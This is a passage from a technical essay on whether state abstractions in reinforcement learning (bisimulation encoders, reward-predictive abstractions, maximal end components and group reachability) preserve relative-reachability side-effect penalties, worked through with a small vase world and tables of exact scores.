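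Storing ground scores in a table indexed by blocks isn't exact either. For "through" from A, undiscounted relative reachability is 0.5 with an intact vase and 0 with a broken one, but the table has only one entry for both. A cautious designer could store the larger number, and with β above 1.8 the agent would then spare an intact vase, but it would also take the detour when the vase was already broken.

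### Encoders that keep only the causes of reward

In a small example, a person can see that the vase is missing from the abstraction. In systems that act on camera images, a neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and training determines what the encoder discards. Several methods aim to train the encoder to produce the kind of abstraction that fails above.

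*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies families of environments that share their underlying states, dynamics and rewards but differ in how they look. It proves, under assumptions about the causal structure, that an abstraction satisfies model-irrelevance in every such environment if it keeps all the causal ancestors of the reward, the variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables. In CartPole, a standard task where a cart balances a pole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle. The cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity are also ancestors because they affect the later position and angle.

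Their algorithm starts from the reward and searches for the variables that cause it, then for the causes of those variables, until it finds no new ones. In the vase world, the reward depends on position, and position depends on the previous position and action. The agent's movement affects the vase, but the vase affects neither position nor reward, so a correct search would discard it and return the three-block abstraction.

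In one of the paper's experiments, an environment has three variables. The third is a noisy copy of the second's previous value and affects neither of the others. After training on three versions of the environment, the algorithm kept only the first two variables. A linear predictor that used these two had no error when the researchers set the third variable to new values, whereas a predictor that used all three had large errors. Removing the third variable clearly improved prediction, but the same method could also remove a variable that records whether a vase in an agent's path is broken, since other variables change it and it changes none of them.

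Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, apply the same idea to images with a method called deep bisimulation for control. Their training signal is the bisimulation metric, a graded version of model-irrelevance that measures how much two states differ in reward and in where they lead. Training adjusts the encoder until the distance between the codes of two images matches

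|r_i − r_j| + γ · (distance between the predicted next codes)

Two states that differ only in whether a vase is broken have equal rewards and lead to the same next positions, so their distance under the exact metric is zero. The encoder also does not have to reconstruct the image, a task that would force it to keep visible details that do not affect the reward.

According to the paper, an encoder trained for walking should also work for running, because both rewards depend on the same features of the robot's body. It will not work for picking up objects, because the objects do not affect the walking reward, so the encoder discards them. Similarly, an encoder trained on a reward that a vase does not affect will discard the vase, so it will not work for an auxiliary reward for keeping the vase intact.

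### Distractions and vases

These encoders are meant to discard irrelevant details, and doing so helps with the task. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots against plain backgrounds, moving coloured circles and natural video. A method based on reconstruction generally performed best with plain backgrounds, but deep bisimulation for control did substantially better than the alternatives with natural video. They also kept the encoder from the walking task fixed while training new policies to stand and run, and it was good enough for both.

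A simulated highway gave a more realistic test. The agent had to drive as far as possible among 20 other vehicles.

| Average over 100 episodes | No separate training of the encoder | DeepMDP | Deep bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove 100 m successfully | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity (lower is better) | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

DeepMDP, a related method, trains its encoder to predict rewards and the encoding of the next state. Deep bisimulation drove the farthest, but its crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's. The same paper describes the sun, the clouds and an obstacle's color as irrelevant to driving, and treats a wall, a car and a truck on the right side of the road as equivalent obstacles. That is reasonable for a reward that counts only progress, steering and collision force, but a side-effect score should distinguish a damaged wall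 from a damaged car.

Clouds and vases differ in one important respect, which is whether the agent can affect them. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, make this explicit in their model of distracting environments. They split each underlying state into a relevant part s and a noise part ξ, whose transitions factor as

p(s',ξ'|s,ξ,a) = p(s'|s,a) · p(ξ'|ξ)

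The noise, such as a video background, changes regardless of what the agent does. Whether the vase breaks depends on the agent's position and action, so an encoder that removed only noise would still record whether it is broken. But the bisimulation metric compares only rewards and transitions between blocks, so an encoder based on it also merges states that differ in something the agent has changed, as long as the change never affects the reward.

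It is less certain that real encoders come close to the exact metric. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact bisimulation metric assigns distance zero to observations that differ only in noise. They also compared five metric-based methods with simpler baselines in 370 task configurations and measured how well each encoder filtered out noise. The metric loss alone added only a marginal benefit, and much of the success of one leading method came from normalisation and from training the encoder to predict its own next code. A trained encoder may therefore retain some trace of a vase, but its training objective doesn't reward this, because a code that contains only position already predicts the task reward and its own next value perfectly.

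The approach is still in use. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation encoder to a model that predicts future codes, and plans in the resulting space. Its stated aim is to suppress visual features irrelevant to the task.

### Abstractions that transfer to other tasks

An abstraction that works for several tasks might also retain the information needed to compute a side-effect score. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020) test how well two kinds of abstraction transfer across tasks in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*. A reward-maximising abstraction lets the agent find a policy that earns as much reward as possible, while a reward-predictive abstraction lets it predict the expected rewards from any sequence of actions.

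Their first example is a three-by-three grid where the agent earns 1 by entering the right column. A reward-predictive abstraction merges the cells in each column into one block, giving three blocks. A reward-maximising abstraction can merge all nine cells. If the cells are weighted equally, "right" then has an average reward of 1/3 and every other action has 0, so the agent still learns to go right. If the reward moves to another column, the agent needs to know which column it is in, and only the three-block abstraction records this.

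To test this more generally, Lehnert and colleagues scored every partition of nine states twice on one task, once by total reward, averaged over 20 ten-step runs, and once by the error in predicting rewards along 20 ten-step random walks. They then evaluated the best 5% by each score on other tasks. They did this for column worlds, for 100 randomly generated MDPs with a common hidden abstraction, and for grids with different walls and goals. In all three families, the abstractions chosen for low prediction error led to more reward on the new tasks than those chosen for high reward. The advantage shrank for the grids when abstractions were limited to three blocks, because navigating a grid requires the agent to know its exact cell.

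In a second experiment, an agent faced 20 tasks in sequence. Each task had one of two hidden abstractions, with frequencies of 75% and 25%. The agent could reuse an abstraction from its collection or add a new one. It collected the correct two and recovered their frequencies when it selected abstractions by reward prediction, but needed at least four or five abstractions to earn the optimal reward when it selected them by reward maximisation.

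In the third experiment, agents learned from experience in five maze tasks with 200 states each. In three of the tasks, each state combined one of 100 positions with a light/dark variable that switched at random and did not affect navigation. The reward-predictive agent learned to merge the light and dark versions of each position in the first task. It reused this abstraction in the third task and in the fourth, which had a different maze, and learned both faster as a result. The reward-maximising agent reused an abstraction only in the third task, which was identical to the first.

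Although these results favour reward-predictive abstractions for transfer, such an abstraction would still ignore whether the vase is intact. From A, any sequence of actions earns the same task rewards whether the vase is intact or broken, so the three-block abstraction predicts those rewards without error. It discards the vase's condition for the same reason that the agent in the mazes discarded the light/dark variable. The new tasks in these experiments had different rewards and transitions, but most shared a hidden structure with the old ones. Lehnert and colleagues point out that merging columns would not help with tasks arranged in rows. Similarly, the task of keeping the vase intact does not share the structure that the three-block abstraction captures.

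### What task-trained networks retain

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two networks with nearly identical architectures, neither designed to merge particular states. One learned the values of actions (with DQN) and the other learned a policy directly (with PPO), and both learned to solve a maze. The value-learning network gave similar internal codes to states that are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, a relation like model-irrelevance that also allows actions to exchange roles, as left and right do in a mirror image. The policy-learning network gave similar codes to states that share an optimal action.

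Grouping states by optimal action is much broader, since 30% of all pairs of states shared an optimal action and only 2.4% were equivalent under the homomorphism. Another value-learning algorithm produced the same pattern as DQN even though it collected its data in the same way as PPO, which suggests that the learning objective causes the difference. In the vase world, both tendencies would make the codes for an intact and a broken vase more similar, because the two states are equivalent for the task and have the same best action. The experiment shows which states training tends to give similar codes, but similar codes can still differ, so it doesn't prove that the distinction is lost.

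Other parts of the training can preserve information that the reward does not require. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, studied world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will develop. In one test, each image contained four variables relevant to a family of predictions and a more prominent distraction. When the model had to predict a single value that combined the four variables, a simple readout from its internal code recovered only about 10% of their variance. Training it to predict all four separately raised this to 76.5%. Each additional independent target made the model retain one more variable, but increasing the weight of the single value did not add any.

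But in another environment, where the four variables were directly visible, training the model to reconstruct its observations was enough to retain all of them, and adding a value target didn't help. A model that reconstructs its camera images may therefore retain a visible vase even if its reward doesn't depend on it. This is not guaranteed, even when the data contain the necessary information. In a further test, models failed to learn a quantity that could be inferred from the sequence of observations but accounted for only about 0.3% of the training loss. These environments were artificial and built to isolate each effect, so the percentages don't carry over to other systems.

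The world model in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) reconstructs observations from its whole internal state but predicts reward from only a set of symbolic variables within that state. It can adapt to a new reward without further experience of the environment, provided that the reward is a function of the same variables. An auxiliary reward for keeping a vase intact meets this requirement only if the variables include the vase's condition.

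## Which merges keep the reachability of every state exact?

Relative reachability depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ_r, but not on the task reward. A designer who wants to preserve relative reachability can therefore ignore the task and compare states by what the agent can reach from them. The exact merges follow from the definition and depend heavily on whether reachability is discounted.

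### A test for merged states

Relative reachability is exact for lookup if and only if merged states have equal reachability to every target. In symbols, whenever φ merges s1 and s2,

R(s1;x) = R(s2;x) for every state x

The condition is sufficient because d_RR(s;s') depends only on the reachabilities from s and from s'.

To prove that the condition is also necessary, suppose that the score depends only on the blocks of the two states and that φ merges s1 and s2. We have d_RR(s1;s1) = 0, and s1 and s2 are in the same block, so d_RR(s1;s2) = 0 as well. This score is an average of the nonnegative terms max(R(s2;x) − R(s1;x), 0), so every term is 0 and R(s2;x) ≤ R(s1;x) for every x. Exchanging s1 and s2 gives the opposite inequality, so R(s1;x) = R(s2;x) for every x.

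Errors in the table about gains in reachability still matter, even though the formula doesn't count gains. A gain from s1 to s2 is a loss from s2 to s1, and the table has to be correct in both directions.

A monitor that never compares certain pairs of states can merge more states. In the two-vase example with a no-op that leaves the vases as they are, suppose we merge the two states in which exactly one vase is broken, so that the blocks record only the number of broken vases. Under the stepwise baseline, breaking one vase scores 2/4, whichever vase it is, and then breaking the other scores 1/4, so the smaller table is correct. The table is wrong if the agent's state has only vase 1 broken and the baseline state has only vase 2 broken. The true score is then 1/4, but the table gives 0 for that pair of blocks because it must also give 0 when the agent does nothing with one vase already broken.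 The results below are for tables that are correct for every pair of states.

### With discounting, no merge is exact

If γ_r is below 1, the test rules out every merge, so only the trivial abstraction is exact. Merging two different states x and y would require R(x;y) = R(y;y). But R(y;y) is 1 because the agent is already at y, while R(x;y) is at most γ_r because the agent needs at least one step to get there from x.

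This excludes even merges that satisfy model-irrelevance. Two identical corridors that lead to identical rooms are interchangeable for any task that treats them alike. But each corridor is also a target, and an agent in the left corridor is closer to that corridor than an agent in the right one is. The resulting error may be small. If two states lead to each other in one step, their reachabilities differ by at most 1 − γ_r, which is 0.01 when γ_r is 0.99, the value Krakovna and colleagues used.

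### Without discounting, merged states must reach each other

At γ_r = 1, different states can have reachability 1 from each other, so the argument above no longer applies. Undiscounted relative reachability penalises only irreversible changes. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with the stepwise baseline, the undiscounted agent avoided the unwanted behaviours in the sushi, belt and box worlds, as the discounted agent did. With a baseline of complete inaction, the discounted agent put the rescued vase back on the belt, but the undiscounted agent did not, because taking a vase off the belt is reversible and therefore incurred no penalty to offset.

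The exact merges follow from an inequality for any three states:

R(s1;x) ≥ R(s1;s2) · R(s2;x)

The proof uses an agent that follows the best policy for reaching s2 and, if it arrives, switches to the best policy for reaching x. What happens after the switch depends only on s2, so both stages succeed with the probability on the right. The best policy for reaching x from s1 does at least as well. The combined policy has to remember whether the agent has visited s2, but allowing memory does not raise the maximum. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Le Roux and Pérez, 2017) points out that policies without memory are enough to maximise the probability of reaching a set of states.

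If the agent can get from s1 to s2 with probability 1, and also from s2 to s1, then the inequality gives both R(s1;x) ≥ R(s2;x) and R(s2;x) ≥ R(s1;x), so the two states have equal reachability to every target x. Conversely, if they have equal reachability to every target, then R(s1;s2) = R(s2;s2) = 1 and R(s2;s1) = R(s1;s1) = 1. Undiscounted relative reachability is therefore exact for lookup if and only if merged states can reach each other with probability 1.

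If s1 and s2 can reach each other, and s2 and s3 can reach each other, then by the same inequality s1 and s3 can too. Mutual reachability therefore divides the states into separate classes. The coarsest exact abstraction has one block per class, and every finer abstraction is also exact.

The inequality also shows that all members of a class are equally reachable from any given state. The table of reachabilities therefore needs only one entry R(b;c) for each pair of blocks, and the score is

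d_RR(b;b') = Σ_c (|c|/|S|) · max(R(b';c) − R(b;c), 0)

Here |c| is the number of ground states in block c. Without this factor, losing a block of a hundred states would count no more than losing a block of one.

In a deterministic world, every undiscounted reachability is 0 or 1, and the classes are the strongly connected components of the transition graph, the largest sets in which a path leads from every state to every other. With random transitions, paths in both directions don't guarantee an exact merge. Suppose the only action in s1 leads to s2 or to a trap with probability one half each, and s2 leads back to s1. Each state has a path to the other, but R(s1;s2) is 1/2, so merging them is not exact. If the agent stayed in s1 instead of falling into the trap, it would eventually reach s2 with probability 1, and the merge would be exact.

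The requirement can also be stricter than the everyday sense of "reversible". In the box world, the agent can push a box to the right and later push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box. Krakovna and colleagues count the push as irreversible because the agent can't restore the starting state. In the extreme case, where the state description includes a clock, the agent could never return to an earlier state, so every class would have a single member and no merge would be exact.

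### The same classes in model checking

These classes are called maximal end components in probabilistic model checking, the field that verifies properties of systems with both choice and chance, such as the greatest probability of ever reaching an error. In *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, Haddad and Monmege (2016) define an end component as a set of states, together with some of their actions, where none of these actions can lead out of the set and they connect every state in it to every other. A single state with no actions counts as a trivial end component, so the maximal end components cover all states without overlapping.

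Le Roux and Pérez use an equivalent definition of an end component, in which the agent can get from any state in the set to any other with probability 1 without leaving the set. They already observe half of the result above, that all states in an end component have the same maximal probability of reaching any target.

Mutual reachability gives the same classes as their definition, even though only their definition requires the agent to stay in the set on the way. Suppose p and q can reach each other with probability 1, and the agent has some chance of passing through a state z on its way from p to q. From z it must still reach q with probability 1, since otherwise the trip could fail. It can also get from p to z with probability 1, because whenever it arrives at q without passing through z, it can return to p and try again. So z belongs to the same class as p and q, and the agent never leaves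 the class on its way.

Haddad and Monmege describe a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the maximal end components. It starts with the set of all states and deletes every action that can lead out of the current set. It then splits the set into strongly connected components and repeats both steps for each part until no part splits further. The algorithm depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities or on rewards. This abstraction therefore takes much less computation to find than one based on Q\*-irrelevance, which requires the optimal values of the ground MDP.

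A designer could also build the blocks from experience. The agents in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments began by assuming that no state was reachable from any other, and updated this assumption after every observed transition. In a deterministic world, states on an observed loop can all reach each other. Unobserved transitions can make the blocks too small but never too large, so every merge is exact. This guarantee fails when transitions are random, because a rare outcome that the agent has not yet seen might lead permanently out of the block.

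### The vase world

In the six-state vase world, the algorithm deletes nothing at first, because no action leads out of the full set. The transition graph has two strongly connected components, the three intact states and the three broken ones. Among the intact states, the algorithm then deletes "through" at A, which breaks the vase. The agent can still go from A to D, on to B and back to A, so this part doesn't split again. The result is one block for an intact vase and one for a broken vase, with these undiscounted scores:

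| Baseline | Vase now intact | Vase now broken |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 0.5 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 |

These four entries replace the 36 scores for pairs of ground states. The coarsest exact abstraction keeps the vase's condition and discards the agent's position, the opposite of what the abstraction built from the task reward does.

The classical order of abstractions does not determine which ones preserve the score. The position abstraction satisfies model-irrelevance, the strictest condition, but does not preserve the score. The vase abstraction preserves it but fails even π\*-irrelevance, the loosest condition, because with the vase intact the only optimal action is "through" at A and the no-op at B. The vase abstraction is not a bisimulation under any other reward either, because "through" leads out of the block of states with the vase intact from A but not from D.

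No merge in this world satisfies both Q\*-irrelevance for the task and the test for relative reachability. Q\* differs between all three positions, so two states that pass both tests have the same position and vase condition and are therefore the same state. The looser a\*-irrelevance allows A and D to share a block within each vase condition, which leaves four blocks. A designer could also keep two separate abstractions, with three blocks for the task values and two for the side-effect score.

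Krakovna and colleagues account for delayed effects by averaging reachability along runs of no-ops. The proof of the test also works for these averages, so preserving them requires merged states to have equal averages for every target, which mutual reachability does not guarantee. Suppose an agent beside a conveyor belt can put a vase on it and can take the vase off again at any time before it breaks. The two states can reach each other, but if the agent does nothing, a vase on the belt breaks after two steps. At γ = 0.9, the average reachability of each intact state is therefore 1 starting with the vase off the belt and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 starting with it on the belt.

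The two states therefore need separate blocks. It is enough to also require that merged states have the same probability of moving into each block under the no-op. The six-state world meets this requirement automatically, because the no-op there changes nothing.

### Why averaging fails

Solving the averaged model is not a reliable way to fill in the table, even when every merge passes the test.

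In one example, states s1 and s2 each have two actions. "Switch" moves the agent from one to the other. Action a leads from s1 to a goal and from s2 to a trap, and the agent can't leave the goal or the trap. Merging s1 and s2 is exact for lookup because each can reach the other. The true reachability of both the goal and the trap is 1 from either state, since the agent can switch before taking action a.

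With equal weights, action a in the averaged model leads to the goal or the trap with probability 1/2 each, while "switch" stays in the block, so both reachabilities fall to 1/2. No other choice of weights makes both exact, because if s1 has weight w, the averaged model gives w for the goal and 1 − w for the trap, and both should be 1.

The earlier proof that planning returns V\* under a\*-irrelevance does not cover γ_r = 1, where the equation can have several solutions. For the goal, s1 and s2 do have equal values and share an optimal action, because without discounting "switch" does not lower the value and leaves the goal reachable. A value of 1 for the block also satisfies the averaged equation, because an agent that switches forever keeps the value it already has. But that agent never reaches the goal, and the correct solution of the averaged model is the smallest one, 1/2.

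In the vase world, averaging happens to get the reachabilities right. With equal weights, "through" breaks the vase with probability 1/3 from the intact block, so an agent that repeats it eventually breaks the vase. But averaging gives the action an expected penalty of 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17 everywhere in the block, whereas the true penalty is 0.5 at A and 0 at B and D. The two-block table gives the penalty for a broken vase but omits the agent's position, which determines which action breaks it. A monitor using the table therefore has to observe or predict the actual transition before it looks up the score.

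### Keeping every exit separate

Model checkers avoid the averaging error by giving the merged block a separate action for each way out. Haddad and Monmege trace this construction to de Alfaro's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (1997), as does *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018). The result is the end-component quotient. Its states are the maximal end components, and an action in component E is a pair (s,a), where s is a ground state in E and a can lead from s to a state outside E. The probability of moving to component F is the ground probability

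P(E,(s,a),F) = P(s,a,F)

There are no weights, because the action specifies which ground state the agent leaves from. In the example, the block now has one action that leads from s1 to the goal and another from s2 to the trap, so both reachabilities are 1 again. In the vase world, the intact block has a single exit, "through" from A, and the broken block has none.

Two comparisons of policies show that the quotient preserves every undiscounted reachability:

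- Whenever a policy in the quotient chooses the exit (s,a), an agent in the ground MDP can walk to s inside the component and take action a there. Once in the target's component, it can walk to the target itself. Each of these walks succeeds with probability 1, so the agent reaches the target at least as often as in the quotient.
- Under a ground policy, each exit has some probability of being the first one that the agent takes, and the agent may also stay inside forever. A policy in the quotient can choose the exits with the same probabilities and otherwise remain where it is. It then reaches the target's component at least as often as the ground policy reaches the target.

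*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this translation of policies to prove the result for any suitable set of end components. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) includes a formally verified proof for maximal end components.

The quotient does not always preserve returns. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) carries rewards over to the exits but notes that this is generally justified only if every action inside an end component has reward 0. The vase world violates this condition because the agent collects its task reward by staying in B. The quotient has no such step, so it loses that reward.

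Some versions also discard information that relative reachability needs. Haddad and Monmege compute the greatest probability of reaching one target, so they merge all the other components without exits into a single failure state. Suppose an agent can go through a one-way door into either a left room or a right room. If the target is a third room, the agent can't reach it from either one, so the two rooms can share a state. For relative reachability, however, each room is also a target, and an agent in the left room can no longer reach the right one. A designer who needs the full table should therefore keep these components separate.

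The quotient also makes reachability probabilities easier to compute reliably. Once each component is a single state, the undiscounted equations have only one solution. Haddad and Monmege note that the equations can have more than one solution without the merge, and that Baier and Katoen's textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) contains an error on this point. When the solution is unique, an algorithm can compute one estimate that rises from 0 and another that falls from 1, and stop when the two are close.

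The usual method computes only the rising estimate and stops when the estimate changes little between steps. Haddad and Monmege tested this method in PRISM, a widely used model checker, on a random walk along a line of 21 positions. A walk starting in the middle reaches the left end with probability 1/2.

| Method | Result | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, stops on a small absolute change | 0.000977 | 10 |
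| PRISM, stops on a small relative change | 0.198 | 780 |
| Rising and falling estimates | between 0.4995 and 0.5005 | 10,548 |

PRISM reported convergence in both cases. In a side-effect score, the first result would make a target that the agent can reach half the time count as almost completely lost. An exact merge doesn't protect the score against such an error in the table.

### Coarser merges for one target

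If only one target matters, states can have equal reachability without being able to reach each other. In an example by Le Roux and Pérez, the agent can get from either p or q to s with probability 1 under one policy, and to t with probability 1 under another. The agent can't be sure of getting from p to q, so the two are not in a common end component, but merging them preserves the reachability of s and of t.

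Le Roux and Pérez capture such cases with the never-worse relation. For a fixed target, a state q is never worse than a state p if the greatest probability of reaching the target from q is at least as high as from p under any transition probabilities that keep the same transitions possible. They prove that merging states that are never worse than each other preserves the greatest probability of reaching the target from every state. After this merge, a planner can delete actions that are never better than the alternatives. The relation covers several older reductions, including those for end components, states from which reaching the target is certain or impossible, and states from which every path leads through a common later state.

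These reductions are too coarse for relative reachability over all states. In the example, merging p and q fails the test because q is also a target, and R(p;q) is below 1 while R(q;q) is 1. Requiring merged states to be equivalent for every target would fix this, but the reductions would then lose their advantage, because they would merge only states that already belong to the same end component. Two states that are equivalent for every target are equivalent when either one is the target, so each can reach the other with probability 1.

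Deleting actions causes a different error. If the target is B with the vase intact, a planner may delete "through" at A, which is useless because it breaks the vase. The broken states then seem unreachable from the intact ones. The score rises from 0 to 0.5 for an agent whose vase is intact when the baseline vase is broken, even though the agent has lost nothing.

Le Roux and Pérez prove that deciding the never-worse relation is coNP-complete, even if every state has only one action, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist. They give rules that find some equivalent states in polynomial time, and report that an earlier prototype of this approach greatly reduced the size of some PRISM benchmark models. *Graph-Based Reductions for Parametric and Weighted MDPs* (2023) extends the relation to other kinds of MDP and leaves open which of them shrink the most.

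Such merges become useful if the score counts only some targets. Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing relative reachability over a set of representative states to make it practical in larger worlds. Merged states then need equal reachability only to the representatives, so p and q can share a block if s and t are representatives and p and q are not. Using representatives also permits some merges with discounting. Each representative still needs its own block, but two other states can share one if they have equal discounted reachability to every representative. In a deterministic world, this holds when both states are the same number of steps from each representative.

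## What changes when reachability is counted for groups of states?

Relative reachability rules out most merges because it treats every state as a separate target, so merged states have to be reachable from each other. But the exact state often doesn't matter. It may be enough that the agent can still reach some state where the vase is intact, regardless of the agent's position. If the target is a whole block of states, bisimulation preserves its reachability exactly. However, a score built from block reachabilities is a different quantity from relative reachability, and its value depends on the labels or rewards that define the blocks.

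### Reaching a block

For a set T of ground states, let N be the number of steps until the agent first enters T. The reachability of T from s is

R(s;T) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

It equals 1 if s is in T. Outside T, it satisfies the same recursion as before:

R(s;T) = γ_r max_a Σ_z p(z|s,a) R(z;T)

Suppose that merged states have equal transition probabilities into every block, for every action, and that T is a block or a union of blocks. Then merged states have equal R(s;T), with or without discounting.

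To prove this, let R_n(s;T) be the best value if the agent has only n steps to arrive. R_0 is 1 inside T and 0 outside. It takes one value per block, because T contains each block either entirely or not at all. Now suppose that R_n also takes one value per block, and call it ρ_n(b). For a state s outside T,

R_{n+1}(s;T) = γ_r max_a Σ_b P(s,a,b) ρ_n(b)

The right side is the same for all states in the block of s, so R_{n+1} also takes one value per block. As n grows, R_n rises to R, so the equality holds in the limit. This is also true at γ_r = 1, because the values start at 0 and rise to the smallest solution of the recursion, which is the correct one.

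Block reachability is also exact when planning in the averaged model. All states in a block have the same P(s,a,b'), so averaging them with any weights leaves that value unchanged, and the calculation above still holds. In the earlier example, averaging halved the reachability of a goal and a trap because the merge was not a bisimulation. Action a led from one merged state to the goal and from the other to the trap.

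The result fails if T contains some but not all of the states in a block. If φ merges s1 and s2, and T contains s1 but not s2, then R(s1;T) is 1, while R(s2;T) is at most γ_r. Reachability must also be calculated separately for unions of blocks. An action that leads to block b or block c with probability one half each reaches each block half the time, but it always reaches their union.

A group version of relative reachability compares blocks b and b' over all target blocks c:

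d_G(b;b') = Σ_c w_c max(R(b';c) − R(b;c), 0)

The weights w_c can be equal or proportional to the number of ground states in c. Either way, a bisimulation makes d_G exact.

### The same result in temporal logic

Model checkers have long relied on a more general version of this result. They check requirements written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas combine labels on states with bounds on probabilities. A typical formula requires that the probability of ever reaching an error is at most 0.01. In *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2011), a state satisfies such a bound if it holds under every policy. If a label marks the states in T, the formula "the probability of ever reaching T is at most q" is therefore true in s exactly when the undiscounted R(s;T) is at most q. States that satisfy the same formulas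 must then have the same reachability of T.

Song and colleagues state the theorem that bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas, and credit the proof to Segala and Lynch. The theorem extends to discounted reachability if we add a dead state to the MDP and make every step lead there with probability 1 − γ_r. The agent then survives N steps with probability γ_r^N, so undiscounted reachability in the new MDP equals discounted reachability in the old one. The old blocks, with the dead state as its own block, still form a bisimulation.

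The converse is false. Song and colleagues show this with two states, s and r, and three absorbing targets, which the agent can never leave. The rows below give the probability of reaching each target after an action.

| Action | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action, in s and r | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second action, in s and r | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Extra action, only in r | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

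For every set of targets, the extra action gives a probability between those of the other two, so it changes neither the highest nor the lowest value. But no action in s matches it, and neither does a random choice between actions, because an agent in s would have to choose each action half the time to reach target 1 with probability 0.4, and it would then reach target 2 with probability 0.35. Merging s and r thus preserves the reachability of every group although it is not a bisimulation. In Markov chains, which have no choice of actions, states that satisfy the same PCTL formulas are always bisimilar.

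### Labels decide which groups exist

These theorems guarantee preservation only for properties that the labels can express. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, require merged states to have equal labels by definition, as do Song and colleagues. MDP abstractions usually compare rewards instead of labels.

Without either, the result is still true but trivial. Suppose all rewards are equal and every action is available in every state. A single block containing all states is then a valid bisimulation, because every action leads into it with probability 1. This block is the only target and the agent is always in it, so the group score is 0 whatever the agent does. If Dean and Givan's splitting algorithm starts from this block, it returns the block unchanged, because it finds no difference to split on.

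*Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Mohagheghi and Salehi, 2023) defines bisimulation by comparing only transition probabilities, so the definition alone would allow a partition that puts every state in one block. The algorithm takes the labels into account through its starting partition, which can put the goal states in one block and all others in a second. The paper also suggests a finer starting partition that groups states by their shortest distance to the goal. This saves work without separating bisimilar states, because they are always equally far from the goal.

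In the six-state vase world, the score for the same broken vase depends on the labelling. The table gives the coarsest bisimulation for each labelling and the undiscounted score for "through" at A with the vase intact.

| What the labels distinguish | Blocks | Group score, equal weights | Group score, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task reward | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Condition of the vase | 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
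| Both | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third row has four blocks but only two labels. The algorithm first separates A from the other intact states, because "through" breaks the vase there, and then separates D from B, because only B leads back to A. The three broken states stay together because no action leads out of the group. Taking "through" makes three of the four blocks unreachable, a loss of 0.75. A designer who finds this too high for one vase can count the two labels as targets instead. "Intact" is a union of three blocks, so its reachability is also exact, and the agent then loses one of two targets.

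### Two vases, three answers

Group scores can differ from ground scores even when the labels cover the right objects. Suppose two vases stand side by side and the agent can strike them left-first or right-first. A left-first strike breaks the left vase, or the right one if the left is already broken. A right-first strike follows the opposite order. The reward is the number of intact vases.

The states "only left intact" and "only right intact" then have equal rewards, and either strike leads from both to "none intact". The coarsest bisimulation merges them, leaving three blocks, for two, one and no intact vases. The undiscounted scores are as follows.

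| Baseline | State after the action | Ground | Groups, equal weights | Groups, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | Only right intact | 2/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Only right intact | None intact | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| Only left intact | Only right intact | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the group score doesn't count the loss of the state "only left intact" because the agent is already in the block that contains it. The only unreachable block is the one for two intact vases, which is one of the three blocks but contains only one of the four states.

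Weighting by size doesn't correct this, and in the second row it causes the opposite error. The agent loses the whole middle block and is penalized for both members, although it could reach only one of them from the baseline. The first break is more serious under the ground score, the second is more serious under the size-weighted score, and the two are equally serious under equal weights. In the previous section, size weights gave the exact ground score because all members of each block could reach one another, which bisimulation does not guarantee.

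The third row could arise if an accident breaks the right vase in the baseline and the agent breaks the left one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with empowerment, a measure of how many states an agent can reliably reach. If an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment may stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the change. Relative reachability avoids this by comparing each target separately. A group score compares only whole blocks, so it does not penalize exchanging one reachable state for another in the same block.

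Whether the two middle states can be merged depends on how their actions are matched. Suppose instead that each vase has its own action, and that striking a broken vase does nothing. "Break the left vase" then has different results in the two middle states, so they are not bisimilar under the definition used so far. Mohagheghi and Salehi let an action in one state match a differently named action in the other, which permits the merge and still preserves block reachability. But for a side-effect score, the no-op should match only itself, because the baseline depends on it.

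The scores differ more when there are more vases. Suppose there are ten vases and one action for each. An action breaks its vase or, if that vase is already broken, the next intact one in a fixed order. If j vases are intact before a break, the ground score for that break is 2^(j−1)/2^10, because the agent loses half of the 2^j states it could reach. The group score with equal weights is always 1/11. With groups weighted by size, it is the fraction of all states that have exactly j intact vases.

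| Break | Ground | Groups, equal weights | Groups, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Sixth | 0.016 | 0.091 | 0.246 |
| Tenth | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

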